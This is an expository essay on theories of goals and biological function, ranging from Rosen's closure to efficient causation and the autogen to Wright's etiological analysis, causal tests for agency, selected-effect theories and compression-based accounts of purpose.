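A seedling uses water and light to build leaves and roots, which take in more water and light. The *organisational account* of teleology holds that an organism's goals come from self-maintaining loops like this one. The organism's overall goal is to maintain its own organisation, and each part's purpose is whatever it contributes to that goal.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* compares the organisational account with Immanuel Kant's. Kant thought that the parts of an artefact fit together because its maker had an idea of the whole, whereas the parts of a tree produce and preserve each other. But he could not see how parts could form such a whole without a guiding idea, so he concluded that the idea of natural purposes was only a guide to research. Defenders of the organisational account reply that mutual production is enough.

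Self-maintenance can be described in terms of *constraints*, which channel a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme directs a reaction. Constraints still wear out, so a living thing has to keep rebuilding them. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) defines *constraint closure* as a regime in which constraints depend on one another to exist and regenerate, and identifies it as the step from a flame to a cell. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but it lacks constraint closure because it does not make its own wick.

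Closure in this sense requires a constant supply of energy from outside, but the system's variables don't have to stay fixed. *Naturalizing relevance realization* notes that the number of enzymes in a cell can vary as long as it stays within limits that keep the metabolism going.

The account avoids backward causation. A heart's earlier beats kept alive the tissues that now maintain the heart, so the heart exists today partly because of what beating does. This is true even if the heart is about to stop.

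### Rosen's metabolism–repair system

Robert Rosen began publishing a mathematical version of this circle in 1958. Let A be a set of inputs, such as nutrients, and B a set of products. Metabolism is a map, f, from A to B. The map can stand for an enzyme, although Rosen ignored what f is made of. Enzymes break down, so the system needs a repair map, Φ, that uses products to make f. Φ wears out too, so the system needs a third map, β, to make Φ.

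| Map | Starts from | Makes | Rosen's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | A | B | Metabolism |
| Φ | B | f | Repair |
| β | f | Φ | Replication |

Formally, Φ is a map from B to H(A, B), the set of maps from A to B that the model allows. β is a map from H(A, B) to H(B, H(A, B)), the set of allowed repair maps, and β(f) must equal Φ.

Something now has to make β, and something else has to make that. Rosen stopped this regress by arguing that one of the products of metabolism can do β's job. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) sets out the resulting equations. With the product B in place of β, they are

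B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = B(f)

In Aristotle's terms, A is a material cause, and the three maps are efficient causes because they bring about the changes. Metabolism makes β, β makes Φ, and Φ makes f. Rosen called this *closure to efficient causation* and proposed that it distinguishes organisms from other systems. The system is still open to material causes, since A comes from outside.

Writers disagree about which part of the model represents the final cause. *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) identifies the final cause of B with H(A, B). This has some logic, because repair turns B into a member of that set. But H(A, B) contains every map the model allows. A useless enzyme made by a damaged repair map could still belong to the set, so the set does not represent what repair is supposed to achieve.

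*An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (Siekmann, 2017) instead treats A, B and H(A, B) all as material causes. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) defines closure as a circular organisation of efficient causes. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) define a final cause as a component's contribution to the continued existence of the organisation that makes the component possible. This definition works better because the useless enzyme makes no such contribution.

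### Why the last map is a postulate

Rosen tried to derive β from the rest of the system. Every repair map turns a given product, b, into some enzyme, so b determines a map from repair maps to enzymes. If that map has an inverse, the inverse takes each enzyme back to the repair map that made it, as β is required to do.

The reversal works only if different repair maps always make different enzymes from b. Suppose there are two products, b₁ and b₂, and two enzymes, f and g. Since each product could become either enzyme, there are four possible repair maps. Two of them turn b₁ into f and differ only in which enzyme they make from b₂, so we can't tell from f alone which repair map made it. Rosen's construction therefore has to exclude some repair maps, a restriction that López-Díaz and colleagues count among the system's main weaknesses.

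Siekmann argues that the derivation is also unnecessary. The only requirement is that β(f) = Φ, so a mathematician can choose any map that meets it and use that map to label any product. But labelling a molecule β does not enable it to build a repair system. Siekmann concludes that β does not follow from the architecture of metabolism and repair, and that researchers should treat closure as a postulate about organisms and test it.

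Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, show what a chemical version could look like. Their simulated system takes in three substances, S, T and U, and runs three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU |
| ST + U → STU | SU |
| S + U → SU | STU |

All three products decay. The regress stops because STU both carries out metabolism and makes the repair catalyst. It has both functions only because the researchers assigned them to it, which supports Siekmann's point.

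When Piedrafita and colleagues removed all forms of STU from the running system, it rebuilt STU and returned to the same steady state. It also recovered when they raised the concentration of ST a hundredfold. But to get started, the system needed an initial STU concentration of at least 0.135 at a low decay rate and 11.46 at a higher one. With less, everything decayed to zero. If the decay rate rose too far, a running system collapsed, and lowering the rate again did not revive it. The units and rate constants are arbitrary, so the simulation shows that such a system is possible but not that any real cell works this way.

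The results also show that stability alone cannot explain why the running state is the goal and the empty one isn't. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) describes closure in Rosen's theory and related ones as a fixed-point condition, which means roughly that the system's processes reproduce the same organisation. The empty state in this simulation is also a fixed point, because without catalysts nothing makes catalysts. It passes the compensation test too, since a small dose of STU decays. A defender can answer that in the empty state there is no longer a system that could have a goal.

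Rosen had also claimed that systems closed to efficient causation have no computable models, which makes the simulation a problem for his theory. Rubin and colleagues defend a weaker claim. They accept that computers can simulate living things in some respects, but deny that an algorithm can fully describe how organisms produce the conditions of their own existence.

### Hofmeyr's fabrication–assembly system

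*A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell* (Hofmeyr, 2021) offers an alternative based on three kinds of efficient cause found in real cells. Enzymes make and break strong chemical bonds, including those that form protein chains. The fluid inside the cell makes these chains fold and assemble into working enzymes and transporters. The transporters in the membrane maintain the fluid, especially its balance of salts. Each kind depends on the others, and none needs a maker outside the cell.

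Hofmeyr also represents formal causes explicitly as instructions, such as genetic sequences. In the simplest *fabrication–assembly system*, a map f₁ follows two instructions to make two kinds of component. An assembly map, Φ, turns these components into f₁ itself and a second map, f₂, which makes Φ. The same machinery can therefore make different parts, including its own, by following different instructions. According to Hofmeyr, this explicit formal cause stops the regress, and the model does not need Rosen's restriction on repair maps.

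This answers Siekmann better than Rosen's derivation does, because biochemists can check each step, but it does not make closure a theorem. *Robustness during Aging* points out that repair mechanisms, such as those that correct DNA mismatches, can themselves be damaged. The paper treats it as an open question whether real repair mechanisms can form a cycle.

### Adding time, and four kinds of system

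Rosen's diagrams leave out time, but an enzyme may act in a fraction of a second and last for hours. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore give each map in an extended fabrication–assembly system its own time scale. A constraint has to last long enough to act, and other processes have to replace it before it fails.

They state a condition meant to stop the system from becoming a simple chain with an outside cause at one end. It requires that, of certain differences between time scales, at least one be positive and another negative. But these differences include both the time scale of assembly minus that of making the assembly map, and the reverse. Whenever the two time scales differ, one result is positive and the other negative, so the condition as written excludes almost nothing.

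The more useful part of the theory separates four conditions that people often run together.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the constraints it needs to continue | A whirlpool |
| Goal-directedness | Favours states and processes that keep it viable | A process settling into equilibrium, or a machine whose goal someone else set |
| Agency | Anticipates, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly | Fixed feedback among variables chosen from outside |
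| Open-endedness | Creates new variables, actions or standards | Adjusting settings within a fixed range of possibilities |

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six measurable signatures of these conditions. The first, the *semantic closure index*, concerns "interpreters", the structures that connect a signal to its effect, such as the receptors on a cell. The index is the share of interpreters, weighted by importance to survival, that the system maintains itself and that make a difference when disrupted. If a cell had three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and depended on a host for the third, it would score 0.8. A thermostat scores zero because it does not maintain its metal strip or its switch, but the score rises if the system's boundary also includes an owner who repairs it. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that the score depends on the boundary and ask researchers to state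 the boundary in advance.

Two other signatures concern action. One measures how well sensing predicts later action and action predicts later sensing. The other tests whether the system's internal states help to predict its future viability, and whether disrupting those states makes it worse at staying viable. Of the remaining three, one counts new and useful ways of interacting with the surroundings, one tests whether novelty keeps appearing, and one compares new skills with the resources needed to acquire them.

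López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the signatures as preliminary and report no measurements of them, but they predict results for several systems, including synthetic vesicles that grow and reproduce without being alive. They say the signatures would be too permissive if the vesicles scored as strong agents. None of the six signatures directly measures goal-directedness, which they connect with recovering from disturbances in ways that preserve viability. Researchers could test for such recovery by blocking a constraint and seeing whether the system's own processes restore it, much as Piedrafita and colleagues did in their simulation.

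### The autogen

Deacon and García-Valdecasas look for the origin of goals in something much simpler than a cell. They argue that many self-organising processes are terminal, meaning that they run towards a limit imposed from outside, as sugar does when it spreads through tea. For example, oil heated from below forms a regular pattern of hexagons. This pattern carries heat away faster than disorderly flow would, so it helps use up the temperature difference that sustains it. The oil and the heating determine the pattern's form, so it has no organisation of its own to preserve or pass on.

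Their hypothetical *autogen* links two such processes. In the first, molecule A helps to form molecule B from raw materials, and B helps to form A. Left alone, A and B multiply until the raw materials run low and the two kinds of molecule drift apart. In the second, molecules of another kind join into a closed shell, as they do in viruses. This process can stall when too few shell molecules remain nearby.

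Suppose the first process also makes shell molecules as a by-product. Shells will then form most readily where catalysis is fastest, so they are likely to close around some of the catalysts. The catalysis keeps the shell supplied with material, and the shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart or using up the raw materials. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, both processes start again and continue until a new shell closes. If enough material has spread out, more than one autogen may form.

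Deacon and García-Valdecasas call this target-directed because the closed autogen preserves the ability of both processes to start again. But they also list a closed shell as a possible terminal state of shell growth. The autogen therefore stops where one of its component processes might have stopped on its own, and once closed it does no work. The contents of the shell must be what distinguishes it. An empty shell would be just as stable but could not rebuild itself after a break. This gives the autogen a simple standard of error, which a ball in a bowl lacks.

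So far, the case for the autogen rests on chemical reasoning. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe how it would probably behave, but they provide no simulation or experiment. They say that such a system could exist and that the theory is testable. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this kind of organisation only a candidate for minimal autonomy until someone shows that it regenerates.

### What counts as continuing, and what counts as a mistake

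The organisational account gives plausible answers about the source of goals in simple cases. Neither a ball in a bowl nor a thermostat has a goal of its own, because the ball does not make the bowl and the thermostat does not make its dial. Feeding squirrels cannot be an acorn's goal, however often it happens, because being eaten ends the acorn's organisation.

It is less clear why the goal should be an oak. A stunted seedling also maintains itself, and if continued organisation meant staying the same, a caterpillar's goal would be to remain a caterpillar. The account has to let an organism continue through such changes, so it needs a standard for which changes count as continuing. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* presents the account as successful overall, but acknowledges that the place of the organism's design in it is still problematic.

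The account explains fatal errors well. The laws of physics apply equally to a healthy chick and one that cannot survive, but only the second has parts that fail to maintain the whole they depend on. Harmless errors are harder to explain. A well-fed mouse that enters an alley it knows is a dead end has made a mistake, even if the detour does not affect its survival.

### Salmon, rescuers and torpedoes

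Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards, so the journey does not serve the fish's own survival. López-Díaz and Gershenson can include the journey in their account because they count contributions to reproducing an organisation as well as to maintaining it. The organisation that continues is partly the offspring's. An account based on the history of selection explains the journey more directly.

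Human self-sacrifice is a stronger counterexample. Someone who drowns while saving a stranger's child preserves neither their own organisation nor that of their offspring. The rescuer wanted to save the child, so assigning the goal to society doesn't remove the problem. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn against treating a group as an agent merely because its members interact. Their measure of skill counts learning only while the learner remains viable, so it excludes self-sacrifice without explaining it.

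Deacon and García-Valdecasas allow for such goals more readily. They discuss everyday actions such as using an umbrella or stirring sugar into coffee, and require only that the work benefit some recipient, directly or indirectly. In the rescue, the recipient could be the child. They also think human purposes developed from a much simpler kind of goal. This is reasonable, but it means that self-maintenance explains how goals began without determining what a particular person wants. That would still require something like an inner representation of the goal.

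Artefacts raise the opposite problem. A homing torpedo follows its target through every turn and destroys itself on arrival. López-Díaz and Gershenson would deny that it is goal-directed, because someone else assigned its goal. It seems better to say that the torpedo is goal-directed but the goal belongs to the people who launched it. On this reading, the organisational account explains who or what a goal belongs to, while other accounts, such as feedback control, explain how a system pursues it.

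López-Díaz and Gershenson would in principle accept a synthetic agent that regenerated its own constraints, had standards based on its own viability and could anticipate. A factory does not qualify merely because it builds robots, and a language model on its own fails to qualify because it does not maintain its hardware or power supply. A virus outside a cell does not rebuild itself either, so it is not autonomous, even though natural selection has shaped both the virus and the cells it infects.

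## Behaviour that occurs because of its consequences

A heartbeat helps to keep an animal alive, and a living animal keeps its heart beating. In the 1970s Larry Wright built a general analysis of goals on this pattern, in which something happens because of its own effects. According to Wright, a system S does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

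On this analysis, a mouse turns right for the sake of cheese if right turns tend to lead to cheese and the mouse turns right because of that tendency. The tendency can have its effect through past turns. The mouse has the habit today because right turns led to cheese yesterday, so no future meal has to cause the turn.

### What a film of the mouse leaves out

Suppose a second mouse has a stiff neck and can only turn right. In a corridor with cheese on the right, films of the two mice look the same, each showing right turns followed by cheese. But Wright's second clause also concerns what the mice would have done if right turns had not led to cheese, which films of the actual runs don't show.

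Even if we know the mouse's complete policy, we can't tell whether it behaves that way because of the consequences, since the same policy could result from learning, natural selection or a lucky accident. This is a serious gap in any formalism that takes a trajectory or a policy and finds the target that fits it best.

The word "because" needs care, though. Wright gave a similar analysis of functions, on which X is for Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample that Wright later conceded. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current clenches his muscles so that he can't let go. He holds on because holding on lets the current through him, but letting the current through is hardly what his grip is for. Wright responded by requiring the consequence to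 be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means that it must be adaptive.

### Moving the cheese

A causal model can test the second clause directly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It contrasts a firm that sets a price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

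Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can change q, p or both.

| Chance of going the chosen way, p | Chance the cheese is on the right, q | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
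|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should switch from right to left when the experimenter moves the cheese to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that choosing left usually takes the mouse right. The stiff-necked mouse chooses right in every case.

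The experimenter must keep the change in place over many runs so that the mouse can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. Here the mechanism variables are p, q and the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from q to the rule means that moving the cheese changes the rule. This arrow points the opposite way to the ordinary arrows, which lead from the mouse's choice to the cheese, but it doesn't imply backward causation, because q describes where the cheese usually is, which is settled before any particular run.

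Two further experiments distinguish ends from means and from mere reactions. In the first, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wanted cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, but one that wanted the right-hand square for its warmth still does. Similarly, offering cheese that doesn't relieve hunger could show whether a mouse wants cheese only for that relief. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can never rank the relief of hunger above the cheese in such a case.

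The second experiment removes the action's effects, after which an agent should stop responding to changes in the outcome. This test excludes the man at the pole without an appeal to virtue. If someone passes a current through him whether or not he holds on, his hand still clenches when the current is on and relaxes when it is off. His grip responds to the current, but not because of anything that gripping achieves.

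The ball in the bowl also fails, as it should. If someone cuts a ledge halfway down the side, so that rolling no longer leads to the bottom, the ball starts rolling exactly as before. (Tilting the bowl would change the ball's direction, but it would also change the initial force on the ball.) If an electrician replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, which is a good explanation of where a thermostat's goal comes from.

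A positive result in this test is stronger evidence than a negative one. A mouse that keeps turning right after the cheese has moved may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed the move. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly if, among other assumptions, the agent chooses the best policy after every intervention. The procedure's output also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

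MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure gives a yes or no where a degree would be more useful, and that it can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them. The second objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the mechanism variables represent the experiments that distinguish the two mice, so a model without them contains less information about why the mouse turns right.

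### The weather and the heating

*Final models* (Compagno, 2023) tries to identify ends from records of what people have already done. It extends the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which intervening on a variable means setting its value regardless of its usual causes. For example, ice cream sales and shark attacks both rise in hot weather, but giving away ice cream all winter would not cause more attacks. Intervening on a variable deletes the arrows that lead into it, and so turns one causal model into another.

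Researchers normally use interventions to find causes, and their models leave out the reason for the intervention. Compagno represents that reason with a *final model*, which includes the intervention as a variable and reverses the arrows between it and the effects the agent intended. It is a second-order model because it describes a change from one causal model to another. The reversed arrow means that the choice depends on the intended effect, while the ordinary causal arrow still holds in the underlying model. In Compagno's example, someone turns the stove on in order to cook noodles, but the cooked noodles do not cause the stove to turn on.

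The worked example is a room with a heater. Good weather and heating each make the room one step warmer, and heating also raises the bill. The causal model does not connect the weather to the heating, so all four combinations are possible. The right-hand columns show which combinations would still occur if a person controlled the heating with a particular aim.

| Weather | Heating | Room | Bill | Aim: warm room | Aim: never hot | Aim: never cold | Aim: low bill |
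|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | Low | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good | Off | Warm | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | On | Warm | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | On | Hot | High | No | No | Yes | No |

Someone who wants a warm room turns the heating on exactly when the weather is bad. The weather and the heating are then correlated, even though they were independent in the causal model. Someone who cares only about a low bill leaves the heating off whatever the weather, so the two are uncorrelated. An observer can therefore tell these aims apart from records of the weather and the heating, without asking the occupant.

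Compagno describes two ways to mistake an effect for an end. Someone who goes to the cinema and meets an old friend there may have gone only for the film, and someone who opens a window for fresh air also makes the room colder. Records of many screenings, or of many windows opened in different seasons, can help separate intended effects from unintended ones.

However, a switch wired to an outdoor thermometer could produce the same two states as a person who wants a warm room. Compagno accepts that final models can be used to identify an action's ends but not to determine whether something is an action, and leaves that second question to the analyst, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. Distinguishing the person from the switch would require an experiment like Kenton and colleagues'. If the radiator stops heating but still adds to the bill, a person who wants warmth will soon leave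 it off, whereas the wired switch will keep turning it on.

Compagno also considers the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that intentions are mental causes. A causal model can include the intention as an unobserved variable between the cold room and the heating, and it allows the same two states. Compagno objects that such a model treats the warm room and the high bill as equal effects and identifies neither as the end. But intentions have content, and a desire for warmth differs from a desire for a high bill. A causal model that represented this content could distinguish the end from the other effect.

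### Hearts that cannot pump

Unlike a mouse, a heart can't change its policy by learning. But the hearts in a lineage of animals can change over generations, and Wright's "because" can refer to that longer process.

Suppose some bacteria have a protein that pumps out a toxin, which protects them completely but slows their growth by 2 per cent. The toxin slows the growth of unprotected bacteria by 10 per cent. When the toxin is present, bacteria with the pump grow 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, times as fast as the others in each generation, and their share of the population rises from 1 per cent to half in about 54 generations. If the toxin then disappears, their share falls back to 1 per cent in about 227 generations. The make-up of the population changes with the pump's effect on growth, even though no bacterium changes its policy.

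*Selected-effect* theories define functions by this kind of history. In Karen Neander's 1991 version, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that contributed to the ancestors' fitness and so caused the underlying genotype to be selected. The function of a heart is to pump blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood and their owners left more offspring as a result. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function because the noise did not cause them to spread.

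This gives the clearest standard of error among the accounts so far. Wright's formula required X to produce Z, so it is hard to see how a heart that fails to pump could still be for pumping. Neander's version drops that requirement. A heart that has never pumped is malfunctioning, because earlier hearts spread by pumping. A kidney that doesn't pump isn't malfunctioning, since pumping is not why kidneys spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most naturalistic accounts of function are meant to allow for malfunction, to explain why a trait is there, and to exclude lucky uses, such as noses holding up glasses.

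The theory also explains well how growing into an oak can be an acorn's goal even though most acorns never do it. Today's acorns exist because some earlier acorns grew into oaks and left descendants.

Selected-effect theories must specify when a function changes. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its distant ancestors' forelimbs were, so Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith count only recent selection. These theories may also be circular, since a heart that can't pump seems to count as a heart only because pumping is its function. Neander and Alex Rosenberg reply that, without knowing the function beforehand, biologists can trace the lineage through inheritance and then divide it where selection for a given effect began and ended.

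The first bacterium with a toxin pump is a harder case. The pump keeps it alive, but no selection for pumping has happened yet. *Rethinking Biological Functions* finds it counterintuitive to deny such a trait a function until generations have passed, and raises the same problem for newly invented gadgets. Capraru proposes adding a clause about contributing to a goal to the historical definition. Tugby bases the whole theory on goals, so that something performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. These proposals give the new pump a function at once, but they need an account of what makes something, such as self-maintenance, the bacterium's goal.

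### A duplicate without a history

Davidson imagined an extreme version of this problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but Swampman has no ancestors. On a selected-effect theory, his heart therefore has no function, so it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

Some philosophers accept this result. Others, including Ruth Millikan, Neander and David Papineau, reply that the theory is about real organisms, so a fictitious one is no counterexample. Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O, which a story about some other clear liquid would not refute. This is a fair defence against Swampman, but the first toxin pump was real and poses a milder form of the same problem.

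A causal test and a historical one can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a swamp mouse, newly formed by chance, turns right on its first run, exactly like a mouse that has learned where the cheese is. By Wright's standard, this turn isn't for the sake of cheese, because nothing the experimenter did with the cheese last week could have affected a mouse that did not exist then. But the swamp mouse can learn, so if the cheese moves it will soon start turning left, and by its twentieth run it will turn as it does because of what turning achieves. Kenton and colleagues' definition would count it as an agent from the start, since it would adapt if the cheese moved, so the two theories disagree about the mouse only until it has learned.

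### Deletion and substitution

The theoretical ecologist Matthieu Barbier thinks that evolution is the wrong place to look for roles, and that most existing mathematics is too. Researchers who ask what a gene, an organ or a word is for tend to end up calculating how it works inside or how it could have evolved. Game theory, for instance, starts only after someone has specified the players, their options and their goals, which many social scientists would call the hard part.

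Barbier wants a mathematics that starts with a simple condition on the whole, such as that an organism is alive or a sentence is grammatical, and derives what each part has to contribute. Grammar comes closest to this. "Cat" is a noun in any sentence, but whether it is a subject depends on the rest of the sentence. A phrase such as "to live forever" can also be a subject.

Two tests would provide the data. In *deletion*, a researcher removes a part and observes how the whole fails. Different kinds of failure would point to different roles. In *substitution*, the researcher looks for other things that could replace the part. Removing a heart stops the blood, and a mechanical pump can replace it for a while, so the heart's role does not determine most facts about its tissue. Barbier also hopes to measure how similar two roles are in unrelated systems, such as a gene in a network and a word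 in a sentence, but has so far set out a programme without the mathematics.

The complaint is fair to many of the formalisms described above, which take a target or a cost function as given. But deletion and substitution only show what a part does for a whole that someone has already chosen. If the whole is a person who can read small print, removing the nose makes the glasses fall, and a strap can replace it, so by these tests the nose's role is to support glasses. The same tests would assign roles to the blood vessels that feed a tumour. Deletion can also miss a part's role when there is a spare, as with one of two healthy kidneys. Requiring that the whole survive avoids some of these results, but the tests can't justify choosing survival.

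### Driftwood and hammers

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, on LessWrong, Ramana, Steve and John discuss whether an object could have a purpose regardless of its context. They start from the idea that a swamp heart is still for pumping. Ramana argues that evolution explains how such an unlikely object came to exist, and that what makes pumping its function is a separate question. Ramana would even say that a hammer is for driving nails because of how its matter is arranged. Steve thinks the hammer's purpose depends on people's intentions, since someone might use it only as a doorstop.

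Steve then imagines pieces of driftwood that fit together into a perfect sphere. John suggests that such a pile has a purpose if the shortest program that generates it works by maximising something, in this case how well the pieces fit. On this view, a purpose is a kind of compression, and anyone could in principle check for one without knowing the pile's history.

John adds that the purpose fades as the pieces spread out, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose that only one in a trillion sets of ten pieces fits together. If a pile contains just ten pieces and they fit, chance is a very poor explanation, so the fit is strong evidence of a purpose. But a beach with 100 pieces contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten, so about 17 of them should fit by luck alone, and finding the same ten pieces there is no evidence of a purpose.

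Steve objects that the laws of physics and the right starting conditions would also compress an ordinary rock. John replies that the measure should count only the compression that remains after using everything the observer already knows, including the principle of least action. This avoids giving the rock a purpose, but it makes the answer depend on the observer's knowledge. Ramana welcomes this, because the answer is objective once the starting point is fixed. A commenter rejects purposes without context, arguing that very different materials can serve the same purpose. Another points out that a hammer dropped into a machine's gears will break the machine, which is not its function, and that it is hard to work out from a hammer when it will do its job.

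Compression seems better suited to detecting past optimisation than to defining a function. If the driftwood washed up by chance, it looks designed but isn't. Compression allows for some malfunction, because a heart with one torn valve is still easiest to describe as a pump with a fault. But calling a heart a pump doesn't shorten its description if it is so deformed that it has no chambers, yet a selected-effect theory still implies that it is for pumping.

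### Adding the "because" to other formalisms

Wright's second clause could repair a weakness in each of the more mathematical accounts. Relative entropy fell in exactly the same way for the gas in two chambers and the dish of cells. The difference would be that the cells switch type at the rates they do because tissues with 90% type-A cells worked better in the past, whereas the size of the hole between the chambers has no such explanation. Biologists could look for evidence of the cells' history in related species that need a different mixture.

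Every rule in optimal control minimises some cost, and the second clause narrows the choice to costs that help explain why the system has its rule. For a thermostat, these are the costs its designers had in mind. Lawvere's categories assign a cost to an acorn being eaten as well as to it becoming an oak. The history of selection identifies becoming an oak as the goal, because acorns have their present growth rules as a result of earlier acorns becoming oaks.

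The other mathematics would still be needed alongside this addition. A history of selection doesn't give a tissue's distance from its target or the most efficient route there, and a yes-or-no test for adaptation doesn't measure how strongly a mouse prefers cheese to bread. The addition also requires more evidence, since researchers must run new experiments or reconstruct a past that may have left few traces.

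This account does not cover some goals. An inventor who spends years on a perpetual motion machine has a clear goal, but nothing the inventor does tends to bring it about, so Wright's first clause fails. Nor has any past success in building such a machine shaped the inventor's behaviour. The work makes sense only in light of what the inventor wants and falsely believes, so an account of this goal would also have to represent those desires and beliefs.
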